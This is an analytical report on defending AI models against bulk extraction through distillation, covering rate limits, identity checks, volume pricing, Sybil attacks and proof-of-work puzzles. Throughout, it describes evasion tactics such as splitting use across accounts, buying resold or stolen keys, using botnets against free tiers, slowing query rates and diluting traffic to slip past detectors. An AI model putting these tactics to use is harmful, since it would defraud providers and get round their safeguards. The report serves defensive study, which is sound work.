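# Access tiers, identity checks and pricing as defences against bulk extraction of AI model outputs

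## Bulk extraction and the three controls on access

Bulk extraction means collecting large volumes of an AI model's outputs to reproduce the model's abilities in another model. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes the basic procedure, in which an attacker systematically queries a deployed model, keeps the pairs of inputs and outputs, and trains a copy on them for a fraction of the original cost. The attacker does not need access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that developers guard against theft. The ability to query the model is enough, and paying customers already have it. To make extraction slower and more expensive, a provider can limit how much each account may use, check who holds the account, and charge more for suspect or heavy use.

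Software usually reaches a model through an application programming interface, or API. A program sends text to the provider's servers and receives the model's text in return. Under its services agreement, OpenAI lets business customers build its API into their own applications and offer those applications to the public, so one account may carry questions from thousands of people.

Providers measure this traffic in tokens, which the Washington think tank CNAS defines in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) as the basic units of data that language models process. In English, a token is roughly a short word or part of one. An API customer typically pays for both the tokens it sends and those the model returns. Providers also sell flat-fee subscriptions, which let subscribers ask more questions at no extra charge until the account reaches a cap. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say in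 a joint September 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese companies that some extractors save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

### From answers to a student model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose someone asks a teacher model to write a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The model returns a function whose only line is `return sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which removes duplicates, sorts the remaining numbers and picks the second-to-last. That person now has a training pair, with the question as the input and the function as the target answer.

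During training the student receives the question and assigns a probability to every possible next token of the answer. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's actual tokens become more probable. For a question $x$ and a teacher's answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the procedure reduces the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

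where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to the next token. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in the formula, which is why the text alone will do. Flaws come across as well. The function above crashes on a list with fewer than two different numbers, and a student trained on many answers of that sort will tend to write functions that crash in the same way.

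A single question-answer pair barely changes a student, so the extractor collects thousands or millions of them. As CNAS points out, it can target particular skills by choosing the questions. Training the student to imitate the answers is a form of supervised fine-tuning, but the extractor can also use the teacher in other ways. It can ask for the chain of thought, the step-by-step working behind an answer, and train the student on that. It can have the teacher remove errors and duplicates from training data it already holds. Or it can have the teacher grade the student's own attempts at a problem and use the grades for reinforcement learning, which strengthens strategies that score well. These uses produce quite different token counts. A chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, while a grade may be a single number, although the request for the grade has to include the work being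 graded.

### Permitted and forbidden distillation

Distillation is not improper in itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls it a widely used and legitimate method in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the post in which it accused three Chinese companies of extracting from Claude. AI labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions with openly available weights.

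Customers also distil models, sometimes with the provider's help. In October 2024 OpenAI announced a tool for this in *Model Distillation in the API* (2024). It let developers use the outputs of large models such as GPT-4o to fine-tune (further train) the cheaper GPT-4o mini. The workflow in OpenAI's developer guide, *Model optimization*, would also suit an extractor: collect inputs and outputs, build a test for the task, adjust the prompt until the large model performs well, then distil its outputs into a smaller model. Microsoft describes a similar service on its Azure cloud, where customers collect live traffic, filter and score it, and fine-tune on what remains. The smaller model, or student, made with OpenAI's tool is an OpenAI model that the customer pays to use on OpenAI's platform, whereas an extractor's student leaves the platform and may compete with it.

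Providers' contracts are aimed mostly at that competition. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the customer owns the model's output but may not use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. As exceptions, customers may fine-tune the models that OpenAI offers for fine-tuning, and may build classifiers and similar tools for organising data if they do not distribute or sell those tools. The agreement also prohibits "model extraction or stealing attacks", trade in API keys, and attempts to get round usage limits. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also forbid customers to develop competing models.

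Anthropic's usage policy is broader than OpenAI's. It forbids customers to train an AI model on Claude's outputs without prior permission and lists "model scraping" and "model distillation", according to the German news site KIberblick in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026). A university group that trains a small student model for a research paper might therefore need Anthropic's consent even if it doesn't count as a competitor of OpenAI.

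### Why one request looks like any other

Whether distillation is permitted or forbidden depends on what happens to the answer after it leaves the provider's servers. The question about the second-largest number could come from a beginner learning Python, a company's coding assistant or an extractor, and the text, the token count and the answer would be identical. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, describes an extraction query as indistinguishable from a legitimate one from the API's side.

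Extraction is harder to recognize from a single query than from many. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt from the campaigns it had detected, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Many honest customers write similar prompts. Anthropic says the campaigns stood out because hundreds of accounts working together sent tens of thousands of variations of the prompt, all aimed at one narrow ability.

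Detection therefore tends to work on batches of traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) puts the problem formally. Let $P_b$ be the distribution of ordinary queries and $P_a$ that of an extractor's queries. A window of traffic in which a share $\rho$ comes from the extractor then follows the mixture

$$(1-\rho)P_b+\rho P_a.$$

The window may cover one account, a group of accounts or the whole stream. The detector compares the window with a sample of known ordinary traffic. Its threshold depends on how many false positives (honest accounts or requests treated as extraction) the provider will accept. As $\rho$ shrinks, the mixture looks more like ordinary traffic and the test loses power, so an extractor is harder to detect if it dilutes its requests with ordinary ones. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once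 and mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests.

Batches can also make an honest customer look guilty. In November 2026 an anonymous poster on the technology forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused the poster's firm of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The post said that the firm trained no models and that the likely trigger was a set of automated benchmarks it reran whenever it changed its AI settings. KIberblick found nothing to confirm the story, and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later, so the post is poor evidence that such a mistake occurred. The mistake is still plausible, because test suites and extractors both send the same structured questions repeatedly.

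### Quantity, identity and price

Because a provider cannot read the purpose of a request from its text, controls on access attach to the account and its use.

Controls on quantity limit how many answers one account can collect in a given time. The simplest is the rate limit, a cap on requests or tokens per account per minute, day or month. Providers often set these limits by usage tier, a level of account standing that also determines which models or features a customer can use. Restricting access to models and features can matter as much as limiting usage. For example, OpenAI at one point offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini only to developers in its tiers 4 and 5, as it noted in *How to fine-tune chat models*.

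Identity controls limit who can hold an account and therefore how many accounts one party can hold. An identity check requires the holder to prove who they are, with anything from a phone number or payment card to a government document or company records. In February 2026 Anthropic reported stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the pathways that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Many honest students and researchers also use these pathways.

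Controls on price raise the cost of collecting each answer. Metered services already charge for use; cost friction is any further charge, delay or computation that the provider adds to make large-scale collection more expensive. For example, Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic can charge for requests that its classifiers block, even when the request was legitimate and the model returned nothing. The reported false positive rate is below 0.1%, so few legitimate requests should be charged this way, but a customer who sends millions of requests could still be charged often.

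The controls depend on one another. If a provider limited each account to 1,000 answers per day, an extractor who wanted a million answers in ten days would need a hundred accounts. Spreading one party's use across accounts in this way is called account splitting, or a Sybil attack in computer science. The extractor could open the accounts in an afternoon if each required only an email address, but the limit would be a serious obstacle if each required a separate set of company records. Account splitting does not avoid a uniform price per token, since a million answers cost the same through one account or a hundred, but it avoids a surcharge on heavy accounts as easily as it avoids a rate limit.

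These controls all depend on the company running them being able to see the account, and often it cannot. CNAS notes that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of it. Resellers, who sell access to a provider's model with or without permission, add another party between the provider and the user.

A separate family of defences changes or hides the output itself. A provider can alter the model's answers so that a student model trained on them learns less, add a watermark (a statistical pattern that lets the provider recognise its own text later), or hide the model's reasoning and show only the conclusion. The evidence on these defences is mixed. *DistillGuard* tested nine configurations of output defences on three benchmarks and found that most gave limited protection against even the simplest attacker.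 *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports early evidence that the amount of data extractors harvest fell by 90 to 99 percent after new measures restricted access to Claude's reasoning. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because a fall in harvested data doesn't show how much worse the resulting student models are.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that whether a defence counts as broken depends on the attacker one assumes. They describe an attacker by its query budget (the number of requests it can make or afford), its data budget and how it interacts with the API. Limits, identity checks and prices all restrict the query budget. These controls overlap with output defences when a provider alters answers only for accounts it already suspects, as the NSA, CISA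 and FBI recommend, or charges for an answer it has withheld.

### Four kinds of user

Access rules affect every account holder, but not equally. Casual users, who ask a few questions a day through an app or a small API account, will seldom reach a limit or notice a modest surcharge. An identity check is a greater obstacle for them. If they must show a passport before getting their first answer, when the account is still worth little to them, some will leave.

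The heavy commercial customer runs a product on the model, perhaps a help desk or a coding assistant, and sends large volumes of similar-looking requests on behalf of its own users. It has company records and can usually pass an identity check, but its traffic can resemble bulk extraction. The warning signs that the NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to monitor include enterprise-scale throughput and new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. A firm would show both on the day it launches a popular product.

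Academic researchers and evaluators study the models themselves. They may send thousands of near-identical prompts to see how the answers vary, often on a small budget, and a researcher who studies distillation may have to train a student model. A few organisations have separate arrangements with developers. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards in a secure on-site environment. A doctoral student with an ordinary account faces the same limits and prices as any other customer.

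An extractor is a person or organisation that carries out bulk extraction without permission. Extractors differ enormously in size. *DistillGuard* describes an attacker who copies a model's capabilities with a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars, whereas the three companies that Anthropic accused of extraction in February 2026 had, by its count, made over 16 million exchanges with Claude. A rate limit strict enough to stop the small attacker would shut out most commercial customers, and extractors as large as those companies can pay for accounts, identity documents and intermediaries in bulk.

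## Theory: when limits, identity checks and prices deter extraction

An access control deters an extractor if it makes the AI model's answers cost more than they are worth to that extractor. The simple cost model here illustrates when that happens. It was created for this report, not taken from published work, and it uses round numbers rather than any provider's actual prices.

### What a token costs the extractor

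Suppose an extractor needs $Q$ tokens and pays the provider's ordinary price $p$ for each. It also needs accounts. Each account costs $a$ to obtain, counting the money, the labour and whatever documents the identity check requires. The rate limit lets an account use $q$ tokens a day, and the provider closes the account after $L$ days. One account then yields $qL$ tokens over its life, so the extractor needs $Q/(qL)$ accounts and its total cost is

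$$C = Qp + a\,\frac{Q}{qL} = Q\left(p+\frac{a}{qL}\right).$$

The term $a/(qL)$ is a surcharge on every token. For example, tokens might cost 15 dollars per million and accounts 20 dollars each, with a limit of one million tokens per account per day. If the provider takes ten days to spot and close an account, the account yields ten million tokens, so the surcharge is 2 dollars per million and the extractor's full cost is 17 dollars per million. If the provider takes half a day, the account yields half a million tokens, which raises the surcharge to 40 dollars per million and the full cost to 55 dollars per million.

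Closing accounts twenty times faster has the same effect on the extractor as making them twenty times more expensive. A 400-dollar account that lasts ten days also adds 40 dollars per million. A provider that is bad at detection can therefore make up for it with stricter identity checks, and one with weak identity checks can make up for them with faster detection.

Expensive accounts and faster account closure affect honest customers differently. Expensive accounts burden light users most. If a customer keeps an account for two years and uses ten million tokens a month, a $400 account cost adds about $1.67 per million tokens. For someone who uses a hundredth as much, it adds about $167 per million, more than ten times the price of the tokens. Faster closure harms honest customers only when the provider closes their accounts by mistake.

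Unlike a flat fee, an identity check can make $a$ small for an honest customer and large for an extractor. An honest person already has a passport and an honest company already has its records, so the check may take them a few minutes. An extractor who wants a thousand accounts has to find a thousand sets of documents.

A rate limit alone adds little to the cost of extraction unless accounts are expensive or short-lived. Under a limit of one million tokens a day per account, an extractor who needs 10 billion tokens within thirty days has to keep 334 accounts running at once. If the provider never closes any of them, the accounts cost 6,680 dollars in total, on top of 150,000 dollars for the tokens.

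### One party, many accounts

How large $a$ can get depends on how hard it is for one party to pass for many. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* studied this for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work without a central operator. The paper distinguishes entities, the real participants, from identities, the names they present. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, two entities can prove they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. A network can therefore require each identity to spend a scarce resource, such as computing time.

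But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. Douceur proved that an attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of that participant can present $\rho$ identities. Nearly the same result holds for account fees. If a student can afford the fee, a company with ten thousand times the student's budget can pay it ten thousand times.

Douceur's second result is that if the network tests identities one after another, an attacker can reuse the same resource for each test and present as many identities as it likes. Phone verification has this weakness if the same number can verify one account today and another tomorrow. For tests based on storage, Douceur suggested repeating the challenge for as long as the identity exists, which forces the attacker to hold all the storage at once. A provider could similarly send a fresh code to each account's number every few weeks,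 so that the extractor has to keep a working number for every live account.

Vouching makes matters worse because, if the network accepts any newcomer recommended by a set number of existing members, that many dishonest members can bring in an unlimited number of others. A provider does something similar when it checks a company once and then lets the company's administrator add users who each get their own limits without further checks.

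Identity checks can still work, because a provider is the central authority that peer-to-peer networks lack. It can refuse to open a second account for the same passport. But *The Sybil Attack* gives no method for ensuring that each entity gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice this takes a manual or in-person process, which is costly and slow at scale, and that the authority must also discover and revoke lost or stolen identities. A provider has to keep paying for both tasks.

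Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how people who can easily change identities affect everyone else. In their model, players meet at random and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Players can see each other's history, but anyone can drop a bad history by taking a new name. Cooperation survives if established players treat all newcomers badly for a while, including honest ones, because a cheat who changes names then has to go through the bad treatment again. Friedman and Resnick proved that when players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation in a large population.

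Low starting limits work the same way. Suppose a new account may use only 0.1 million tokens a day for its first ten days, and one million a day after that. An extractor whose 20-dollar accounts last ten days now gets one million tokens from each instead of ten million, so its surcharge rises from 2 to 20 dollars per million. A customer who stays for two years goes through the slow period only once. But a firm that launches a product in its first week may need the higher limit most during those ten days.

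Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to avoid the mistreatment of newcomers. One is an entry fee, which lets players trust newcomers at once but excludes honest people who expect little benefit from joining. The other is an anonymous certificate, which an issuer grants to each person only once for a given setting. For model access, such a certificate would let a provider count people without learning who they are, and would prevent a person who lost an account for extraction from getting another. The issuer, rather than the provider, would have to check that each applicant is new.

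### Prices that rise with volume

A provider might prefer to leave small users alone and charge heavy users progressively more. Suppose an account that uses $x$ tokens pays

$$T(x)=px+\frac{c}{2}x^2,$$

where $c$ sets how steeply the price climbs. An honest customer who needs $Q$ tokens and keeps one account pays a surcharge of $cQ^2/2$ over the ordinary price.

The extractor splits its use over $n$ accounts. Because each additional token in an account costs more than the last, an even split is cheapest, with $Q/n$ tokens in each. The extractor's surcharge, including the cost of the accounts, is

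$$S(n)=n\cdot\frac{c}{2}\left(\frac{Q}{n}\right)^2+an=\frac{cQ^2}{2n}+an.$$

More accounts reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative $-cQ^2/(2n^2)+a$ to zero gives the best number of accounts, and putting that number back into $S(n)$ gives the lowest surcharge:

$$n^*=Q\sqrt{\frac{c}{2a}},\qquad S(n^*)=Q\sqrt{2ac}.$$

The honest customer's surcharge grows with the square of $Q$, but splitting keeps the extractor's proportional to $Q$, so the extractor pays a flat price per unit.

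Suppose $Q$ is 10,000, with tokens measured in millions, $c=0.01$, and each account costs 20 dollars. The extractor opens 158 accounts, puts about 63 million tokens through each, and pays a surcharge of about 6,300 dollars. An honest customer with one account pays a surcharge of 500,000 dollars. Both also pay 150,000 dollars for the tokens. If the provider makes the schedule four times as steep, the customer's surcharge quadruples, while the extractor's only doubles.

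Stronger identity checks narrow the gap slowly. At 2,000 dollars per account, the extractor's surcharge rises to about 63,000 dollars, spread over 16 accounts. Making accounts a hundred times more expensive therefore raises the surcharge only tenfold. The extractor would do better with one account than with two only if each cost more than 250,000 dollars. Below that price, steep volume pricing falls mainly on honest heavy users, who keep to one account because their contract forbids them to avoid the limits or because they have only one set of company records.

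Fast detection makes volume pricing nearly irrelevant to the extractor. If the provider closes each account after ten million tokens, the extractor needs 1,000 accounts anyway, and none buys enough to reach the higher prices. The rising price adds only 50 cents per account, or 500 dollars in all. The honest customer, whose account stays open, still owes the 500,000 dollars.

Any charge that rises with an account's running total has the same weakness. This includes the computational puzzles that *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes in place of money. Volume discounts have the opposite effect because they reward an extractor for concentrating its use in a few accounts, where the provider can see it more easily.

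Economists worked out the general problem long before language models. In *Consumer Strategies Limiting the Monopolist's Power*, Alger (1999) analysed a monopolist that sells bundles of fixed quantity and price to consumers who value the good either highly or less highly. If consumers can buy several bundles, the firm cannot charge more per unit for large bundles, because large buyers will buy several small ones. If consumers can instead share a bundle, the firm cannot offer quantity discounts, because small buyers will split a large one. If they can do both, the firm has to charge the same price for every unit.

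Extractors can engage in multiple purchase by splitting their use across accounts, and in joint purchase by sharing premium subscriptions, a practice the NSA, CISA and FBI described. Alger also found that a discount on the large bundle does not always stop people from buying several small ones, since two small bundles may come closer to the quantity they want. One party can therefore hold several cheap flat-fee plans even when the expensive plan costs less per token.

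In Alger's model, an extra purchase costs the buyer nothing beyond its price. Setting $a$ to zero in the formula above gives the same result, because the extractor then pays no surcharge. With a positive account cost, the provider can raise prices somewhat with volume, by an amount that depends on the identity check. Katz (1984), in *Nonuniform Pricing with Unobservable Numbers of Purchases*, reached a less strict conclusion than Alger. A firm that sees the size of each purchase but not how many purchases one person makes may still find it most profitable to charge more per unit for larger ones.

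Most recent work on language model pricing leaves out extraction, so it provides a useful baseline. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, found that a monopolist does best with a menu of two-part tariffs, each a fixed fee plus a price per token, with higher markups for more intensive users. In a later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, the buyer commits to a budget and then spends it on tokens that the provider sells at marginal cost. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, concluded that the best price per task does not depend on volume. In their model, the cost of serving tasks at a given speed and quality is proportional to their number, so the provider has no cost reason to charge heavy users more or less per task.

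These models assume that each buyer picks one contract from the menu, so they don't cover a buyer who takes a hundred contracts under different names. In McDougall and Sankaralingam's model, a provider's costs give it no reason to make prices rise steeply with volume, so it would have to justify such prices by the harm of extraction. Buyers who can wait also choose slower and cheaper service in their model. An extractor building a training set can usually wait, so its $p$ is probably the lowest price on the list.

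### Arbitrage-free pricing

Sellers of data face a similar problem. A company that charges for each database query must ensure that a buyer cannot piece together an expensive answer from cheaper ones. Prices that prevent this are called arbitrage-free. *Dealer* (2020), a paper on marketplaces for data and models, notes an earlier finding that this requirement conflicts with flexible pricing and often leads to unreasonable prices.

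*Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace* (Chen, Koutris and Kumar, 2018) extended the idea from queries to whole models. A broker trains the best model it can on a seller's data, then adds random noise to each copy it sells, with more noise for buyers who pay less. A buyer could try to get a more accurate model for less than its listed price by buying several noisy copies and averaging them. Averaging two copies halves the variance of the noise, a measure of its spread, because independent errors partly cancel.

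Let $x$ be the inverse of the variance, so that a higher $x$ means a more accurate copy. The best weighted average of two copies with accuracies $x$ and $y$ has accuracy $x+y$. Chen and colleagues proved that a price $\bar p$ is arbitrage-free exactly when it increases with $x$ and satisfies

$$\bar p(x+y)\le \bar p(x)+\bar p(y).$$

Mathematicians call this second property subadditivity. If a copy with variance 1 costs $100, a copy with variance one half may cost at most $200, because anyone can make it by combining two of the cheaper copies.

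The rising price for tokens fails this test at every quantity. An account that uses $2x$ tokens pays $cx^2$ more than two accounts that use $x$ each. Splitting is worthwhile once that saving exceeds the cost $a$ of the second account, when total use passes $2\sqrt{a/c}$. In the worked example, this threshold is about 89 million tokens if an account costs 20 dollars and about 894 million if it costs 2,000 dollars. An honest business that uses more than this has the same reason to split its use across accounts as an extractor does.

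Subadditivity also prevents a provider from charging a premium for bulk collection. A single answer is useless for training a rival model, but a million answers on one subject may be enough, so the provider would want to charge more than a million times the single-answer price for all of them. It cannot do so if prices are arbitrage-free. To charge extra for the collection, the provider must be able to identify buyers well enough to tell that one party is collecting the answers.

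The theorem does not apply directly to language models. Chen and colleagues restricted their analysis to strictly convex training objectives, which roughly means objectives with a single lowest point, as in linear and logistic regression. The survey *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) names this as the main limit of the scheme. The training objectives of large neural networks are not strictly convex, and users of these networks buy answers rather than noisy copies of the weights. The argument about combining cheap purchases does not depend on convexity or on selling weights, so it still applies to language models.

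### What the data is worth

An extractor gives up when the cost exceeds the value $V$ of the data to it:

$$Q\left(p+\frac{a}{qL}\right)>V.$$

Extracted outputs are worth no more to the extractor than the price of the cheapest substitute of similar quality, however profitable the student model may be. The extractor could instead hire experts to write the answers, use its own computing power to generate and filter data, or query another company's model.

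These substitutes differ greatly in price. Suppose an expert charges 50 dollars to write a worked solution of 2,000 tokens. A million tokens of such solutions cost 25,000 dollars, far more than any surcharge in the examples above. But if another provider sells answers that are almost as good for 3 dollars per million tokens, the extractor will not pay 55. Limits and prices therefore deter extraction most easily when the model has close rivals, and least easily when it has abilities that no other model has, which is when the provider has most to lose.

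The extractor also has costs that the provider doesn't control. Libon and colleagues point out that good prompts are expensive to produce at scale. An extractor that has to write its own prompts has less money left for accounts, so a smaller surcharge will stop it.

The effect of prices and limits depends heavily on how many tokens an extractor needs, as three hypothetical cases show. The hobbyist needs 5 million tokens, in line with the *DistillGuard* attacker who spends tens of dollars. The start-up needs 100 million. *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (2026), an ordinary research paper, used a similar amount: 94.4 million tokens of distillation data from GPT-4.1, with which it trained a student model in about five hours on a single H100 chip. The well-funded lab needs 10 billion tokens, roughly the total for the 16 million exchanges Anthropic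 counted, at 600 tokens each. The amounts below are total costs in dollars, assuming a price of 15 dollars per million tokens and a limit of one million tokens per account per day.

| Extractor | Tokens alone | 20-dollar accounts lasting 10 days | 20-dollar accounts lasting half a day | 2,000-dollar accounts lasting 10 days | 2,000-dollar accounts lasting half a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 75 | 95 | 275 | 2,075 | 20,075 |
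| Start-up | 1,500 | 1,700 | 5,500 | 21,500 | 401,500 |
| Well-funded lab | 150,000 | 170,000 | 550,000 | 2,150,000 | 40,150,000 |

A hobbyist willing to spend a few hundred dollars on a private copy of a model gives up when accounts cost 2,000 dollars, and so does a student with an innocent project of the same size. Closing accounts quickly is unlikely to affect the hobbyist, because 5 million tokens give a detector little evidence.

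The start-up is the easiest of the three to deter. It needs enough tokens to leave a pattern, and 21,500 dollars may already be more than a narrow skill is worth to it, especially if an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) is good enough.

For the lab, 550,000 dollars is a small expense. Even the 40 million dollars in the last column is less than a sixth of the 250 million that the same quantity of expert writing would cost at the price assumed above. In that case, though, the lab would need 20,000 accounts that pass a demanding check, and it might run out of usable identities before it ran out of money. It might also be able to buy the accounts in bulk for far less, depending on the resale market.

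In *Distilling The Moat*, the technology blogger dshr (2026) doubts that prices can deter extraction at all. dshr argues that AI companies have to either defend against distillation or price it out, but that higher prices would lose them enterprise customers they need and free access is an essential marketing tool. dshr imagines an extractor with a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, that controls five million internet addresses. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, one of the three companies it accused. Spread over such a botnet, they would come to fewer than three per address. Each address would stay within a free allowance, so the extractor would never have to pay.

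In the cost model, $p$ is zero here and $a$ is the cost of a hijacked address. The example assumes that a new address is enough to get a new allowance. If the free tier also requires a phone number, five million addresses are of little use without as many phone numbers. An identity check therefore weakens this otherwise strong argument against free access.

dshr also argues that distillation works so well because providers subsidise their services, and that it would be unaffordable if the services were very profitable. That doesn't follow from the deterrence condition. A price well above the provider's own costs may still be far below what the data is worth to a lab. A further point in the post holds up better: extractors can spread their queries over all the closed models that have the ability they want. One provider's surcharge may then protect that provider and send the extractor to the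 next, with little effect on how much extraction takes place overall.

### The provider's objective

A provider that cared only about extraction could close its API. In practice it wants to keep the sum of three costs as low as possible:

$$H+U+K,$$

where $H$ is the harm from the extraction that still takes place, $U$ is the value of the honest use that the controls drive away, and $K$ is the cost of running the checks. It should tighten a control only as long as the fall in $H$ is larger than the rise in $U$ and $K$ together.

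Suppose a provider gets a million new accounts a year and introduces an identity check that costs 2 dollars per account. If 3 percent of honest applicants leave because of the check, and each would have brought in 100 dollars, it costs 2 million dollars a year to run and loses 3 million in revenue. It is worth having if it prevents more than 5 million dollars of harm a year. That depends on which extractors it stops, and a check that turns away thousands of hobbyists but no labs may not prevent that much.

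The provider can reduce $U$ and $K$ by checking only accounts whose use passes a threshold. For an extractor, the threshold works as a rate limit on each unchecked account. With a threshold of 10 million tokens per account, the lab in the table could avoid the check by spreading its use across 1,000 accounts, and the hobbyist would never reach the threshold. A threshold is useful only if opening unchecked accounts is costly or the provider can recognise that the same extractor controls them.

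$H$ is the hardest of the three to estimate. The extractor is also a paying customer, and in the example the lab's tokens bring the provider 150,000 dollars. The harm comes later, from competition. *Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets* describes one way this can happen. An intermediary sells solutions to problems, sends each problem to whichever models can solve it most cheaply, and undercuts the providers it buys from. In a test on repairing software faults with GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek v3.2, simple strategies of this kind earned net profit margins of up to 40 percent. A distilled student model gives such intermediaries a cheaper supplier, which may reduce the teacher's revenue. If several intermediaries compete, consumers pay less, so part of the provider's loss is a gain to consumers.

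### Stolen accounts, resale and changing tactics

The cost model assumes that the extractor pays for its own tokens. With a stolen account or API key, the victim pays for them, including any volume surcharge, so the price $p$ drops out of the extractor's costs. The identity check is no obstacle because the real owner has already passed it, and an established account may have a higher rate limit than a new one. The extractor's remaining cost per token is the price of the stolen credentials divided by the number of tokens they yield before someone notices, so speed of detection matters even more than in the basic formula.

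When access is resold, an account no longer identifies who is using it. Anthropic says that commercial proxy services supplied access to the labs it accused, and that these services spread traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms. A reseller can split the cost of each account among many customers, so an extractor who buys from it may pay only a fraction of $a$. Traffic from the reseller's honest customers may also lengthen $L$.

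The model also treats $q$, $L$ and $Q$ as fixed, although the extractor can change all of them. Suppose an account that uses one million tokens a day lasts half a day, while one that uses 0.2 million a day lasts twenty days. The slower account yields 4 million tokens instead of half a million, so the surcharge on 20-dollar accounts falls from 40 to 5 dollars per million. To collect 10,000 million tokens in about a month, the extractor must run some 1,700 accounts at once instead of 334, but it buys only about 2,500 in total instead of 20,000. Slowing down stops being useful only if the provider detects extraction from an account's total use, regardless of pace, or from the combined activity of the whole group of accounts.

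$Q$ falls when extractors choose better data. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between a provider that alters its outputs while keeping them useful and a student that adapts by giving more weight to the most valuable examples. On two sets of mathematics problems, adaptive students recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability than tests with passive students had suggested. An extractor that learns more from each answer can buy fewer answers, so a surcharge per token adds less to its total cost.

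Attackers can also switch targets. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The data had become more valuable, so a surcharge high enough to deter extraction from the old model might not have been enough for the new one.

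## Experiments with charging each query for what it reveals

An extractor can avoid a price that rises with volume by splitting its use across accounts. A provider could instead price each query by how much its answer reveals about the model. An extractor would then pay more than an ordinary customer for the same number of answers, provided its queries are more revealing. In the main experiments, the charge is computation instead of money. The user's machine has to solve a puzzle before it gets the answer, and more revealing queries bring harder puzzles.

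### Postage paid in computing time

Requiring users to do a computation for each request began as a remedy for junk email. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1993) proposed that anyone writing to a stranger first compute a "pricing function" of the message, the time and the recipient's address. The function has to be moderately hard to compute and easy to check, for example taking the sender ten seconds and the recipient a hundredth of a second. One candidate was the square root of a number modulo a 1,024-bit prime. Finding the root takes about a thousand multiplications, but the recipient can check it with one, by squaring it.

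Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice ten seconds of computing per message, but a million junk messages would occupy a machine for almost four months. The scheme fails if computing many values of the function together takes less time per value than computing one. Dwork and Naor also wanted a secret shortcut for computing the function, so that an authority could let approved bulk mail through for a fee.

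Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's PC cost about a dollar a day to run, that the spammer would want to clear another dollar, and that the going rate for spam could rise to 0.1 cents per message. The spammer would then need to send 2,000 messages a day, so a puzzle must take at least 43 seconds to prevent this. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, but spammers can buy faster machines than most people own. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor's *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* proposed puzzles limited by memory speed, which varies less between machines than processor speed, but even these left a fourfold difference. With that difference, honest senders could send only about eight times the average number of messages.

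Spammers can also steal computing time. If they controlled a million infected computers, a puzzle would have to take 346 seconds to keep spam down to 1 percent of legitimate email, and the limit on each sender would fall to four times the average. Many honest senders exceed that, especially in the hour after they switch on their computers. In a British internet provider's logs of about 50,000 customers, the two limits would have interfered with 5 and 13 percent of legitimate senders respectively.

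Liu (2007) replied in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* that the puzzles could still work if their difficulty depended on the sender's reputation. Newcomers would get hard puzzles until they had sent a few legitimate messages, and anyone caught sending spam would go back to hard puzzles for a while. This suited email because, by one security company's figures, more than 95 percent of messages from previously unseen addresses were malicious, whereas most new customers of an AI provider are presumably honest. Spam is also easy to recognise once it arrives, but an extraction query may look ordinary even after the model has answered it.

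### A puzzle matched to the query

Dziedzic and colleagues replaced reputation with an estimate of how much information each account has obtained. Their experiments used image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels.

The estimate comes from differential privacy, a mathematical measure of how much an output can reveal about any one training example. Let $d$ and $d'$ be two training sets that differ in a single example, and let $M$ be a randomised procedure that produces an output from a training set. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $S$,

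$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta.$$

With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the output is almost equally likely with or without the example, so it reveals almost nothing about it.

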